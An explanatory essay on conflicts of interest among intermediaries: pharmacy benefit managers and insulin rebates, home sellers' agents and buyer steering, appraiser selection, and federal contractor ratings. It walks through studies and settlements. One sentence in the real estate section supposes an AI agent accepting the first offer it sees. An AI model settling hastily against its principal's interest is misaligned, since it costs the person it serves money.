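A single employer has little power over a drug company, but a manager that buys for tens of millions of people can credibly threaten to exclude a drug. *A Free Market Solution for Drug Distribution*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, describes this group purchasing as the main reason that managers benefit consumers.

The insulin figures partly support this argument. The net price of Humalog kept rising for the first few years of exclusions, then began to fall around 2014 or 2015. Sanofi reported that between 2012 and 2022 the net price of Lantus in commercial and Medicare plans fell by about 55%, while the average out-of-pocket payment for Lantus patients in those plans rose by about 45%. Sanofi is not a neutral source, but if its numbers are right, the managers won large discounts while many of the patients who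 needed the drug paid more.

Evidence from other drugs also favours having someone negotiate. *Pricing Intermediaries in Prescription Drug Markets*, a 2019 conference paper, combined data on the negotiated prices of anti-cholesterol drugs with a model of how makers compete over time. It estimated that managers reduced overall spending by 15% compared with a market without negotiation. That comparison does not show whether managers would have saved more or less if drug makers had not been paying them.

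Conti, Frandsen and colleagues (2021), in *Common Agent or Double Agent*, use a theoretical model in which the manager is a "common agent" that runs formularies for many plans at once. Drug makers compete for the best places by bidding rebates, much as in an all-pay contest, where the losers also bear the cost of their bids. In the model, formularies make the drug market more efficient, but when a few managers dominate, they capture the gains and neither consumers nor drug makers benefit. In the version due to appear in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, Powell, Conti and colleagues (2026) add that formularies improve efficiency even with only one manager. More competition between managers would change who receives the gains without making the market more efficient.

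Three managers dominate the US market, so the concentrated version of the model is more realistic. The result supports the managers' claim to be useful but undermines the claim that consumers receive the benefit. It comes from a model, not pharmacy records, so it cannot show how large the gains are. *Do Middlemen Raise Drug Costs* (Che, 2025) examines a related trade-off, in which a manager's market power helps it bargain with drug makers but may weaken its incentive to act for consumers.

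The claim that rebates lower premiums needs a clear point of comparison. A plan that covers drug A is better off with the rebate than without it, but the manager could also have chosen drug B. Suppose the plan in the invented example has 1,000 members, of whom 20 take the drug each month. Choosing A over B saves the plan $600 a month, or 60 cents per member, but the 20 patients together pay $1,600 more. Even if the employer used the entire saving to cut premiums, the members as a group would be $1,000 a month worse off.

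The American Action Forum, a think tank, warned in 2024 that restricting the managers' business model might not have the desired effect on drug costs and premiums. In this example, a rule that moved patients from A to B would raise premiums slightly but reduce the total that members pay, so premiums alone are a poor test of such a rule.

OptumRx's own marketing, as the FTC quotes it, suggests that managers can threaten to exclude drugs without also seeking large rebates, though managers might argue otherwise. The company advertised its Premium formulary as having the "most rebates" and its Premium Value formulary as having the "lowest net spend". Both excluded drugs. Premium Value reduced net spending by a further 5–10% by "de-emphasizing rebates", yet Premium was the most widely used of OptumRx's standard formularies. Some employers may have disliked Premium Value's particular exclusions.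 The FTC's explanation is that employers increasingly focus on rebates when they choose a manager. If so, the clients themselves were using a poor proxy for savings.

### The settlements

Express Scripts settled with the FTC in February 2026. It paid no fine and did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to AJMC's *FTC Reaches Settlement With CVS Caremark to Curb Insulin Rebate Practices* (2026). The FTC's analysis in the Federal Register (2026) describes a ten-year order that covers drugs in general as well as insulin. On its four standard commercial formularies, Express Scripts must stop favoring the high-list-price version of a drug over the low-list-price version, unless the low-list-price version has a higher net cost or its maker cannot supply enough of it.

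Express Scripts must also develop a "standard offering" for employers and other plan sponsors. Under it, patients' payments are based on a drug's net cost, and patients benefit from rebates at the pharmacy counter. Express Scripts does not guarantee rebates to the sponsor or accept payments tied to list price from drug makers. It also reports each drug's costs and any payments made to the sponsor's brokers or consultants. The changes are due by January 2027 or, for several terms, January 2028, according to King & Spalding's *FTC's "Landmark" Settlement with Pharmacy Benefit Manager Express Scripts* (2026). A monitor will check compliance for three years after the order takes effect.

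The formulary rule compares versions of the same drug. It would have helped patients who wanted the unbranded Humalog, but it does not appear to cover a cheap rival from another company, such as Semglee when it first came out. It also would not protect drug B in the example if A and B came from different makers.

Clients can also turn down the standard offering if they ask for other terms in writing and acknowledge that they have read an explanation of what they are giving up. Only the fully insured plans of Cigna, Express Scripts' parent company, must adopt the new limits on patients' payments. Other plans may save money by refusing. In the invented example, a plan that keeps coinsurance on the list price and prefers drug A pays $105. If it bases coinsurance on the net price, the least it can pay is $135, by preferring drug B. Before the settlement, plans could apply rebates at the pharmacy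 counter, but most chose not to.

The savings will therefore depend heavily on take-up. The FTC expects the settlement to reduce patients' out-of-pocket costs by up to $7 billion over ten years. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *FTC deal over insulin prices forces Cigna’s Express Scripts to overhaul policies*, the agency did not explain how it reached that figure. It amounts to an average of at most $700 million a year, compared with the $722 billion the United States spent on prescription drugs in 2023.

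Caremark accepted similar terms in July 2026. The FTC says that this agreement "locks in place" up to $8.5 billion in savings over ten years and makes possible up to $4.5 billion more through rebates at the counter. Some of the $8.5 billion might have been saved anyway, because the order lets Caremark keep programmes that already cap what patients pay for insulin. Mintz's *FTC Reaches Second Insulin Pricing Settlement* (2026) finds that Caremark's order sets the insulin caps in dollars, whereas Express Scripts' requires only that patients pay less than they would under their plan. Caremark's order leaves out Medicare, Medicaid and plans bought on the government insurance exchanges. Like Express Scripts, Caremark may agree to other terms with clients that want them.

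In October 2026, six Democrats in Congress criticised both settlements for imposing no fines and returning no money to patients. They doubted the terms would do much to lower drug costs, according to NCPA's *Democrats attack FTC settlements with PBMs* (2026). NCPA represents independent pharmacists, who have long-standing disputes with the managers.

The FTC paused its case against OptumRx on 12 June 2026, five days before an evidentiary hearing was due to begin, to consider a proposed agreement that will stay confidential unless the Commission accepts it (FTC, *Order Withdrawing Matter from Adjudication*, 2026). In late October, the agency's case page, *In the Matter of Caremark Rx, LLC*, still listed the case as pending and showed settlements only with the other two managers. *Court dismisses PBMs' lawsuit against FTC following insulin settlements* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the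 managers had also sued the FTC over the case, and that a court dismissed their suit as they moved to settle. The litigation has changed how two of the companies must do business, but it has not produced a finding that any of them broke the law.

### Separating managers' pay from list prices

The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, became law hours before the FTC announced the Express Scripts settlement, and King & Spalding notes that some of the act's changes overlap with the settlement's. For Medicare drug plans, the act limits pharmacy benefit managers to flat service fees that do not depend on a drug's price, starting in 2028. For employer plans, it requires managers to hand over all the rebates they receive.

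Both rules address the conflict between the manager and its client, but neither changes the price used to calculate a patient's coinsurance. The invented example shows why this could matter. The table compares the effects of changing the manager's pay, the coinsurance or both. It omits the manager's flat fee, which would be the same for either drug.

| Rule | Patient pays (A / B) | Plan pays (A / B) | Manager keeps (A / B) |
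|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $125 / $45 | $105 / $135 | $30 / $0 |
| Manager passes on all rebates and earns a flat fee | $125 / $45 | $75 / $135 | Same for both |
| Coinsurance applies after rebates | $57.50 / $45 | $172.50 / $135 | $30 / $0 |
| Both changes | $50 / $45 | $150 / $135 | Same for both |

Changing only the manager's pay gives the plan a stronger reason to choose A, because the plan now receives the whole $300. The manager no longer gains from A, but it will probably do what the plan prefers if it wants to keep the contract. Changing only the coinsurance makes the plan prefer B, as the patient does, so only the manager still benefits from A. With both changes, the patient and the plan are better off with B, and the manager has no reason to object.

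The standard offerings in the two settlements come close to making both changes, but employers can decline them. King & Spalding, a law firm that advises the drug industry, also expects managers to devise "creative and aggressive" replacements for fees based on list prices. For example, a manager could charge the maker of drug A a fixed fee of $30 and the maker of drug B nothing. The fee would not depend on the list price, but it would give the manager the same reason to prefer A.

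## Real estate agents and the incentive to close quickly

A homeowner who sells through a real estate agent pays the agent a percentage of the price. Both gain when the house sells for more, but the agent receives only a tiny share of any increase and bears much of the cost of waiting for it.

### Who gets the money from a higher price

*Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005) describes the usual American commission. The seller pays 6% of the sale price, which her agent and the buyer's agent split equally. Each agent gives about half of that share to a brokerage firm, so the seller's agent keeps about 1.5% of the price.

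Suppose the owner of a $300,000 house could get $11,100 (3.7%) more by waiting to sell. According to *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (2005), an NBER study summary, the owner would receive $10,434 of this and her agent $167. The other $500 or so would go to the buyer's agent and the two agents' firms.

While a house is unsold, the agent keeps advertising it, showing visitors round and holding open houses. If this takes $200 a week in money and time, an agent who keeps 1.5% of the sale price gains from another week only if it raises the price by more than $13,333. Letting agents keep a little more of the commission may not help much. Levitt and Syverson cite a study that found no difference in prices or selling times for RE/MAX, a brokerage whose agents pay a fixed fee and keep their full commission. That study covered few sales, and even an agent who keeps 3% of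 the price has little reason to wait.

An owner who understands the agent's incentive to close quickly may still do well to follow the agent's advice, because the agent knows the local market better than she does. But she learns only part of what the agent knows. An agent who wants her to accept an offer will call it excellent whether or not it is. In Levitt and Syverson's model, the owner therefore ignores the praise and learns only whether the agent wants her to accept.

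### When agents sell their own houses

Agents sometimes sell houses of their own, and then they keep the seller's share as well. An *own-account comparison* sets what intermediaries do for themselves against what they do for clients. Researchers have also applied it to fund advisers' own portfolios. The method's appeal is that nobody has to define good service in advance, because the agent's conduct as an owner supplies the standard. The difficulty is that the gap it measures can have three parts:

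observed gap = distortion in service + difference in the houses + difference in what the owners want.

Only the distortion in service counts against the agent, so a researcher has to rule out or subtract the rest.

Levitt and Syverson studied about 98,000 home sales in 34 Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002, including about 3,300 in which an agent owned the house. Their records came from the Multiple Listing Service, the shared database where agents advertise homes to one another. Agents' houses sold for about 12% more than other houses on the same block, but they were also larger, newer and better equipped. After adjusting for the block, the features of the house and some of the words in its advertisement, Levitt and Syverson estimated the gap at 3.7%, or about $7,700 on a median-priced house. Agents also kept their own houses on the market 9.5 days longer.

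If agents exploit what their clients do not know, the gap should be wider where clients know less. An owner on a street of near-identical houses can learn a lot from her neighbours' sales, and since the late 1990s owners have been able to look up prices online.

| Sales compared | Agents' extra price | Agents' extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with the most varied houses | 4.3% | 9.5 |
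| Blocks with the most similar houses | 2.3% | No significant difference |
| 1992–1995 | 4.9% | More than 14 |
| 1996–1999 | 3.2% | Just over 7 |
| 2000–2002 | 2.9% | 2.5 |

Agents also treated buyers who had no agent differently. Such a buyer is valuable to the seller's agent, who keeps the whole commission. Agents got about 1.9% more from these buyers when selling their own houses but nothing extra when selling for clients, perhaps because hard bargaining could have lost them the double fee.

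### Other explanations for the gap

Agents' own houses may be better in ways that the records miss. Levitt and Syverson reply that better houses should sell faster, whereas agents' houses sold more slowly. They use the same argument to reject the idea that agents work harder when selling their own houses, but it is weaker there. Rutherford, Springer and Yavas (2007), in *Evidence of Information Asymmetries in the Market for Residential Condominiums*, point out that an agent can search harder for buyers and still take longer to sell if he also asks a higher price. Working less hard for clients would still be a conflict of interest, though a different one from advising them to sell too cheaply.

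Rutherford and his co-authors first studied houses and found a premium of 4.5–7.0% for agents, with no significant difference in selling time. They later found a similar premium for condominiums in the same area, but there agents waited longer to sell. Condominiums resemble one another more than houses do, which leaves less room for hidden differences in quality. Clients should also have a better idea of what their condominiums are worth, so the result fits the information theory less well than the Chicago figures do.

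A more serious challenge comes from the wording of the advertisements. Levitt and Syverson had adjusted for several dozen words and phrases, such as "granite" and "needs updating". Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, started with the 2,000 most common words in the listings and used an algorithm to select more than 1,000 that helped predict either the price or whether an agent owned the house. Words that predict ownership matter because a feature with little effect on prices overall may still distinguish agents' houses from their clients'.

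Without these words, Liu and his co-authors estimated a premium of 3.3% in Atlanta and 4.0% in Phoenix, close to the Chicago figure. With them, the premium fell to 1.7% in Phoenix and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in Atlanta. Agents' advertisements in Phoenix were more likely to mention granite slabs or travertine floors, and less likely to mention an estate sale or a need for "TLC". The premium came back when the researchers shuffled the descriptions at random among the houses, so adding a thousand variables was not enough by itself to remove it. They also found that agents generally did not keep their own homes on the market longer. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), again attributes the earlier premiums to missing information about the houses.

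Their data are mostly more recent than Levitt and Syverson's, and clients had probably become better informed by then. That can't be the whole explanation, because the unadjusted premium was still 3–4%. The method may also adjust for too much. An agent who describes his own kitchen in detail and a client's only briefly has done less for the client, but the method would treat part of that difference as a difference between the kitchens.

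Clients' impatience is a less convincing explanation, because they would need to discount the future at about 140% a year to prefer the quicker sale at these prices. Some clients do have good reason to hurry, however. *Who Is "Misleading" Whom in Real Estate Transactions?* used MLS data from Indiana and found that the homes that sold faster and for less than agents' homes were mainly owned by institutions, which were keen to sell. An agent who gets a bank a quick sale at a modest price may be doing what the bank wants. Pay is not the only possible cause of haste, since an AI agent may take the first offer it sees even with no commission at stake.

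Sales by agents' relatives offer another way to separate the effect of advice from that of ownership. *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* finds that sellers with a real estate licence earn a premium of about 1.6%, or $3,200, and that their spouses, siblings and parents earn about the same. The relatives do not work in real estate, but they can presumably get frank advice from someone who does. The premium was smaller where public property records were more informative, as would be expected if it came from better information.

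Together, these studies suggest that 3.7% overstates what clients lose. A loss of one or two per cent seems more plausible, and in some cities there may be none. Even a 1.7% loss on a $300,000 house is $5,100, of which the agent would have received about $77.

*Do real estate agents have information advantages in housing markets?* reports that agents in Singapore also had an advantage when buying their own homes, paying 2.54% less than other buyers did for comparable ones. Part of the discount came from spotting bargains, but more came from bargaining power. The comparison is with buyers in general, so it doesn't show that agents withhold this advantage from clients.

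### What a seller's broker adds

An agent who gives a client worse service than he gives himself might still get her a better price than she could get alone. Comparing sales with and without a broker would test this, but the comparison is difficult in most of America because sellers have traditionally needed a broker to list a home on the Multiple Listing Service (MLS), and the listing is valuable in itself.

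In *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?*, Bernheim and Meer (2008) studied home sales on Stanford University's campus, an unusual market because the university advertises homes for free whether or not the seller uses a broker. Only faculty and some senior staff can own the roughly 800 homes there. Brokers took part in 133 of the 755 sales in the sample between 1980 and 2008.

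Homes with brokers sold for much more on average, but mainly because they were better homes. When Bernheim and Meer adjusted for the homes' recorded features, the difference nearly disappeared. When they compared sales of the same home at different times, using a broker reduced the price by 5.9–7.7%. The lower price and the broker's commission together cost the average seller nearly $100,000.

The sample is small and comes from an unusual market, and the researchers could not compare the same seller with and without a broker, so sellers who hired one may have cared more about convenience. But in *Do Sellers’ Brokers Raise or Reduce Home Prices?*, an earlier draft of the revised paper, Bernheim and Meer (2010) argue that well-educated owners in a small market with good information should be harder to exploit than most. The owners seem to have taken the result seriously. After a draft circulated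 on campus in late 2006, the share of sellers using a broker fell from 59.5% to 28.6% in a year.

The Stanford estimate does not easily apply to sellers elsewhere, who may need a broker to reach buyers. But it suggests that an agent's local knowledge, apart from the value of listing the home, can be worth less to the seller than she loses from the agent's conflict of interest.

### Steering buyers towards higher commissions

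Buyers depend on an agent to choose which houses they see. Before 2024, the seller usually decided how much commission to offer the buyer's agent. Agents could see the offer on the multiple listing service (MLS), but buyers could not. On a $500,000 home, a 2.5% commission brings the buyer's brokerage $2,500 more than a 2% commission. An agent who keeps 60% of the brokerage's commission therefore earns $1,500 more if the client buys the house with the higher rate.

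*Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017) studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Listings that offered the buyer's agent a commission below 2.5% were 5 percentage points less likely to sell than similar listings that offered more, in a market where 65% of listings sold. Those that did sell took about 12% longer and sold for nearly the same price.

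Barwick and colleagues found that homes offering the buyer's agent a lower commission were less likely to sell, and they checked three other explanations. They compared listings of the same property at different times, in case low-commission homes were less appealing. They adjusted for how far each asking price exceeded the price they predicted, in case the sellers were more patient and holding out for a better price. The seller's own agent might also have been making less effort, so they compared homes that the same agent had listed in the same year for nearly the same pay. Among these, the homes that offered less to the buyer's agent were still less likely to sell.

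*Et Tu, Agent?* (Barry, Fried and Hatfield, 2025) looks for steering at an earlier stage, when buyers' agents watch the MLS and forward promising homes to clients. Clients then look those homes up online, so if agents skip low-commission homes, those homes' pages on the property site Redfin should get fewer views. The study covered 265,000 listings in 30 markets from June 2021 to February 2022, according to McCombs School of Business' *Lowering Commissions Can Slow Home Sales*. It found fewer page views even for homes whose commissions were only slightly below the local norm. Homes with the lowest commissions took 33% longer to sell and, in a typical market, faced a 75% greater risk of not selling at all.

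Estate agents' trade groups deny that their members steer buyers. They argue that agents have a legal duty to put clients first and would lose business if they hid suitable homes. The page views are hard to reconcile with this defence, because buyers could not see the commissions and had no reason of their own to avoid these homes. But both studies measure what happened to the listings, which mainly shows the effect on sellers. They do not establish how often buyers missed the home that would have suited them best, or how much they lost as a result.

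Most sellers avoided steering by offering the usual commission. In the Massachusetts data, 90% of listings offered either 2% or 2.5%. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model of commissions, advisers give honest advice when the payments are equal. The housing market may come close to that result, but at a high cost, because the threat of steering keeps sellers from offering less. New brokerages that charged low commissions were also less likely to grow large than those that charged high ones.

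### After the 2024 settlement

In March 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the main American trade body for estate agents, agreed to pay $418 million to settle a class action by home sellers. The settlement's new rules took effect that August. According to RISMedia, they require buyers to sign an agreement with their agent and ban offers of commission on the multiple listing service, the database where agents share listings. Barry and colleagues note that buyers' agents can generally still find out what a seller is offering.

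A written agreement could weaken the motive to steer. Suppose a buyer has promised her agent 2.5% and the seller of a $400,000 home offers only 2%. If the buyer has to make up the missing $2,000, the agent earns 2.5% whichever home she chooses. The buyer then has her own reason to avoid the home, but she can weigh the $2,000 against what she likes about it. If the agent quietly accepts whatever the seller offers, the agent still has a motive to steer her toward sellers who offer more.

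The average commission for buyers' agents barely changed between the third quarter of 2024, when it was 2.36%, and a year later, when it was 2.42%, according to Inman's *Buyer's Agent Commissions Rebound In Wake Of Settlement* (2025). The difference is $240 on a $400,000 home. The figures come from Redfin (2025), itself a brokerage, and are based on sales by its own agents and partners. Redfin said the rate was roughly back to its level when NAR announced the settlement, and linked the rise to a slow market in which buyers could bargain harder.

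Other evidence supports this. The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Finds NAR Settlement Has Not Delivered Lower Costs* (April 2026) presents a survey of housing counsellors who work with first-time buyers. BAM's *New Study Calls Out Price-Fixing Patterns Among Buyer Agents Post-Settlement* covers research by the Consumer Policy Center, in which 95% of agents quoted fees between 2.5% and 3%. Final fees can differ from quotes, and Redfin's lower average suggests that some clients negotiate.

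Earlier state laws on buyer agreements gave little reason to expect commissions to fall quickly. Real Estate News (2025) describes a Federal Reserve analysis of 15 states that had introduced such laws, some as early as the mid-1990s. The analysts found no evidence that the laws had affected commissions. The settlement goes further by removing compensation offers from the MLS, and RISMedia mentions a 2025 estimate that fully separating the two agents' pay would eventually cut rates by 53%. These figures don't measure steering, which agents could have stopped even if fees stayed the same. Repeating the page-view test on newer listings would be more informative than another average commission figure.

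Some critics now worry more about "pocket listings", homes that agents market privately instead of on the MLS. A private sale can be quick and easy for the agent, but fewer buyers compete for the house. *Aging and Housing Returns* (Amornsiripanitch, Strahan and Zhang, 2025) found that older sellers were more likely to sell this way and earned lower returns than younger ones. Part of the difference came from poorer upkeep. But when reforms made private listings more transparent, such listings became less common and the age gap in returns narrowed, which suggests that how agents sold the homes also mattered.

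*Zillow Claims Off-Market Sellers Lost Over $1.3 Billion* (Garza, 2026) reports a larger and more disputed estimate. The property site Zillow calculated that private listings cost sellers $1.36 billion between 2023 and 2025, and that sales in which one agent represented both sides cost them another $1.49 billion. Zillow's own business depends on agents listing homes publicly.

### Appraisers who let the deal close

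The findings so far cover how agents advise clients, steer them and sell homes, but not how agents rate suppliers. An agent who urges a client to accept an offer, or leaves a house out of an email, does not record a judgment that later clients could consult. The closest case to a supplier rating in housing is the choice of an appraiser, who values a home before a lender agrees to a mortgage.

Lenders generally base the loan on the lower of the contract price and the appraisal. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 with a 10% deposit, and the appraiser values the house at $285,000. A 90% loan is now $256,500, so she needs $43,500 in cash instead of $30,000. She may be grateful for the warning and negotiate a lower price, but everyone who earns a fee when the sale completes has reason to be annoyed by the low appraisal.

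When a mortgage broker or loan officer decides which appraiser to use again, they are rating a supplier, and a list of preferred appraisers records that rating. If one appraiser correctly values 10 homes out of 100 below the contract price and another never values a home below it, a broker who earns money only on completed loans will prefer the second. Anyone who later uses the broker's list to find an accurate appraiser will be choosing from those who rarely stop a sale.

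Levitt and Syverson wondered why more home sellers do not hire an independent appraiser, who would have no stake in the final price. An appraiser has no such stake when the owner pays a flat fee for an opinion, but this is less true when the appraiser relies on a loan officer for the next job.

Appraisals for American home purchases seldom fall below the contract price, and many match it exactly. Independent, unbiased estimates of a fair price would fall below the contract price much more often. But appraisers normally know the contract price, which is good evidence of what a house is worth because a buyer and seller agreed to it. The pattern could therefore reflect pressure from lenders or just heavy reliance on the contract. A better test would track whether appraisers lose work after a low valuation.

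Thomas Hubbard's research on vehicle emissions tests in California, which Levitt and Syverson cite, offers more direct evidence of this kind of selection. Inspectors tended to pass cars even though failing them would have brought in repair work. Drivers rewarded lenient inspectors with repeat business, while the public was exposed to the exhaust.

American regulators responded to the problem in appraisals by changing who chooses the appraiser. In 2007 New York's attorney general sued the appraisal company eAppraiseIT and its parent, alleging that they had let the lender Washington Mutual influence which appraisers valued homes for its loans. The Home Valuation Code of Conduct followed in 2009. It barred mortgage brokers and lenders' sales staff from selecting appraisers for mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed buyers of home loans. The Dodd–Frank Act of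 2010 replaced the code with federal rules that prohibit pressuring appraisers to reach a particular value.

Many lenders now order valuations through appraisal management companies. This puts some distance between the loan officer and the appraiser, but the management company also needs repeat business. If the lender's sales staff can persuade it to drop a management company whose valuations hold up too many loans, that company has the same reason to favour obliging appraisers.

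## Effort, disputes and bribes in procurement

A loan officer who picks obliging appraisers closes more loans and earns more. American officials who grade government contractors get the same salary whatever grade they give, but giving an honest low grade takes time and trouble.

### How federal contractors get their grades

A 1994 law made past performance an important test for firms that bid for federal contracts. Hawkins (2014) explains the reasoning in *The Efficacy of the Government's Use of Past Performance Information*. Officials should choose better if they know how a bidder did last time, and contractors should work harder if they expect the next customer to read about their performance.

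Officials record their grades in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS). According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), the government changed its purchasing rules in 2013 to require all agencies to use this system and to standardise the factors they grade.

Suppose the Army hires a firm to write inventory software for a supply depot. The depot's clerks are the end users, but the programme manager will often write the assessment of the firm, and she may never use the software herself. She grades quality, schedule, cost control and management separately, and must justify each grade in writing. The definitions adopted in 2013 require different evidence for each rating level.

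| Grade | What the contractor did | What the official has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | Met the requirements and exceeded many | Several significant events that benefited the government, or one very large benefit |
| Very good | Met the requirements and exceeded some | One significant event that benefited the government |
| Satisfactory | Met the requirements | Only minor problems, or major ones that the contractor put right |
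| Marginal | Missed some requirements | A significant event that the contractor struggled to overcome, its effect on the government, and the notice that told the contractor about it |
| Unsatisfactory | Missed most requirements and is unlikely to recover in time | Several such events, or one very serious one, and the notices |

Managers above her review the draft. One of Hawkins's interviewees counted three layers of them. The contractor then has 14 days to comment on the assessment, rebut it or add to it. If the two sides disagree, someone senior to the contracting officer (the official authorized to sign the contract) considers the objection, but the agency makes the final decision.

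Other agencies can read the finished assessment when the firm next bids. They must consider past performance in many competitions, but they decide how much weight to give it relative to price and technical approach. Federal law requires them to treat a bidder with no record neutrally, so a firm that did badly is not marked down for it if nobody writes the assessment.

### What a bad grade costs the official

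"Satisfactory" is the easiest grade to justify. To rate the depot software "marginal", the manager has to describe the problem and the harm it did, and cite the letter or deficiency report in which the government notified the firm of it. If she handled the problem by phone in March, she may not have the paperwork to support a low grade in September.

The contractor may also dispute the grade, because a bad one can keep it from winning future work. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled in *Todd Construction v. United States* that contractors can bring legal claims over their performance evaluations. Few disputes reach court, but an official can't predict which ones will.

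In an invented example, a satisfactory grade takes the manager one hour to write. A marginal grade takes six hours and has a 30% chance of causing a dispute that takes another 40, so it takes her 18 hours on average. If the marginal grade is the honest one, then at $80 an hour, honesty costs her office an extra $1,360. If the honest grade has a 5% chance of saving another agency from a $200,000 failure, it is worth $10,000 on average. That is more than seven times the extra cost, but her office bears the cost and an agency she may never deal with gets the benefit.

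Saving effort and avoiding disputes lead to slightly different grades. An official who only wants to save time will give "satisfactory" to good and bad contractors alike, because praise and criticism both need evidence. One who mainly fears a dispute will give whatever grade the contractor will accept, which may well be "very good". That higher grade also takes little extra effort if the contractor supplies a list of its own achievements.

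This makes the overall distribution of grades hard to interpret. The share of top grades could fall because officials have become stricter, or because they are busier and have stopped writing up good work. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the grades with something the rater does not control, such as delivery dates or the number of faults users report.

### Missing reports

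The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system before the 2013 changes. GAO's *Federal Contractors* (2009) estimated that 22,904 contracts at the defence, homeland security and energy departments and NASA required an assessment in fiscal 2007. Only 7,007 (31%) had one. The Air Force did best at 47%, and the Department of Homeland Security worst at 13%. Homeland Security disputed its figures, but GAO stood by them, and the department agreed it needed to do much better.

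GAO also reviewed 62 contract solicitations and spoke to 121 contracting officials. The agencies considered past performance in all 62, and in 38% they ranked it first, or joint first, among the factors other than cost. But many officials said past performance rarely decided who won. They relied mainly on technical approach or cost, partly because they doubted that the assessments were objective and found it hard to judge whether an old contract resembled the new one. GAO did not choose a representative sample, so these answers may not hold for the whole government.

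Their doubts were reasonable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contracts go badly. If 31% of both good and bad contracts get a report, the database holds 310 reports, 31 of them on bad contracts. If officials give an honest low grade to one bad contractor in five (GAO did not estimate this share), only about six of the 100 failures appear in the database as failures. When a buyer finds a grade of satisfactory or better, the chance that the contract went badly falls only from 10% to about 8%. She would learn much more from a low grade, but she will rarely find one.

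Most of the officials used the government's shared database, but they also sent questionnaires to other contracting officials and interviewed contacts at other agencies. Those conversations left no record for the next buyer to read, but they may have been franker than the formal reports because the speaker did not have to send the contractor a draft.

Improvement came slowly. A U.S. Senate hearing during the 2013–2014 Congress opened with a complaint that information on contractors was scarce, spread over several databases and sometimes "just plain wrong". Hawkins cites the system's own figures, which show overdue assessments rising from 5.3% of those required in 2007 to 10.1% in 2010. Both figures are far below GAO's 69%, perhaps because the system counted only contracts that someone had registered in it.

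### What eight officials said

Hawkins wanted to know why the assessments were unreliable and interviewed eight people who wrote them. Seven were programme managers and one was a contracting officer. They worked on aerospace or information technology contracts, and their experience ranged from a single assessment to more than 50.

The interviewees' accounts fit the idea that honest grading is too much trouble. Two said that officials were too busy to monitor contractors and document the results. Another said that contractors press the government hard over the exact wording of assessments, and expected them to be "watered down" as a result. One recalled a bid protest in which a colleague spent about three days on the stand defending how the government had evaluated past performance. The government won, and the interviewee credited its careful records.

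Some ratings were lenient because the government shared the blame. One interviewee thought many contractors would have deserved much lower ratings if the government had supported them and communicated with them properly. In such cases, a manager who documents the contractor's failure may also have to document her own. Some errors went against the contractor, as interviewees also mentioned raters taking revenge.

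They disagreed about whether the assessments were useful. Three of the seven who discussed it thought the assessments made choosing a contractor less risky, and four did not. Four of six thought the assessments motivated contractors. A rating can motivate a contractor even if later buyers ignore it, as long as the contractor believes they might use it.

Eight interviews are enough to show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are. Hawkins found the interviewees among his own contacts in one military service, and people who agree to talk about a system may have stronger complaints than those who don't. Even in a random sample, three out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 82%. Hawkins calls the study exploratory and says that nobody knows how inflated the ratings are. He infers that the distortion is large from how seldom buyers use past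 performance to tell bidders apart, but they would also seldom use it if the ratings were honest and most bidders were equally good.

### The plan to record only failures

In their 2025 drafts of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2026, both houses of Congress proposed to stop grading defence contractors and record only what they did wrong. HSToday's *House, Senate Seek to Overhaul How DOD Evaluates Contractors* describes the aim as replacing subjective evaluations with a standardised "negative-only" system.

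Representative Elise Stefanik introduced the House version. It would have required contracting officers to include only negative events that materially affected the contract or the government's interests, and to record each one within 30 days of verifying it (Edwards, 2025, *Congress Eyes 'Negative-Only' Evaluation System for DOD Contractor Performance*). These events included defective products, late deliveries, false claims and serious cybersecurity failures (SmallGovCon, *2026 NDAA*). Software would have calculated a score, adjusted for the number and value of the firm's contracts. Contractors would have been able to see and challenge the data.

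Congress left the ratings overhaul out of the negotiated act, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, and GovWin did not find it in the final text either (*Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, 2026). The president signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. SmallGovCon, a blog by government contracts lawyers, had expected the overhaul to survive because the two drafts were so similar. USFCR wrongly tells contractors in *What's Changed in Past Performance Evaluation* that the act mandates the change.

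The Pentagon therefore has no negative-only system to implement, at least under this act. The idea did not return in the first drafts for fiscal 2027 either. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), as its committee reported it in June, has no acquisition section with a heading about contractor ratings, and neither does the House committee's text on Bill Sponsor.

The Department of Defense can also change its own rules. Its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* replaces its rules on contract administration, under an executive order to keep only rules that are required by law or needed for sound purchasing. Some form of rating will probably remain, because the U.S. Code's *Policy regarding consideration of contractor past performance* calls for standards for evaluating past work.

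The act did change what counts as experience. Section 824 gives the department a year, until 18 December 2026, to issue guidance on when to accept commercial projects as evidence of past performance. This should help good firms that are new to defence work. But a bidder can choose its happiest customers as references, and a private customer has even less reason than an official to spend time on a candid report. Congress seems to have foreseen some of these problems, since the guidance must also cover how to validate such references. In another section, Congress asks the department to use direct feedback from end users when it decides how to spend its acquisition money, but PilieroMazza does not mention any similar change to the ratings.

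### Would negative-only ratings be more honest?

The plan would have removed one kind of rating inflation. Without top grades, contractors couldn't lobby for them and officials wouldn't have to write paragraphs of praise. An officer can also defend a report of a late delivery more easily than a subjective rating. If the law requires her to report the delay, she can tell the contractor that she had no choice.

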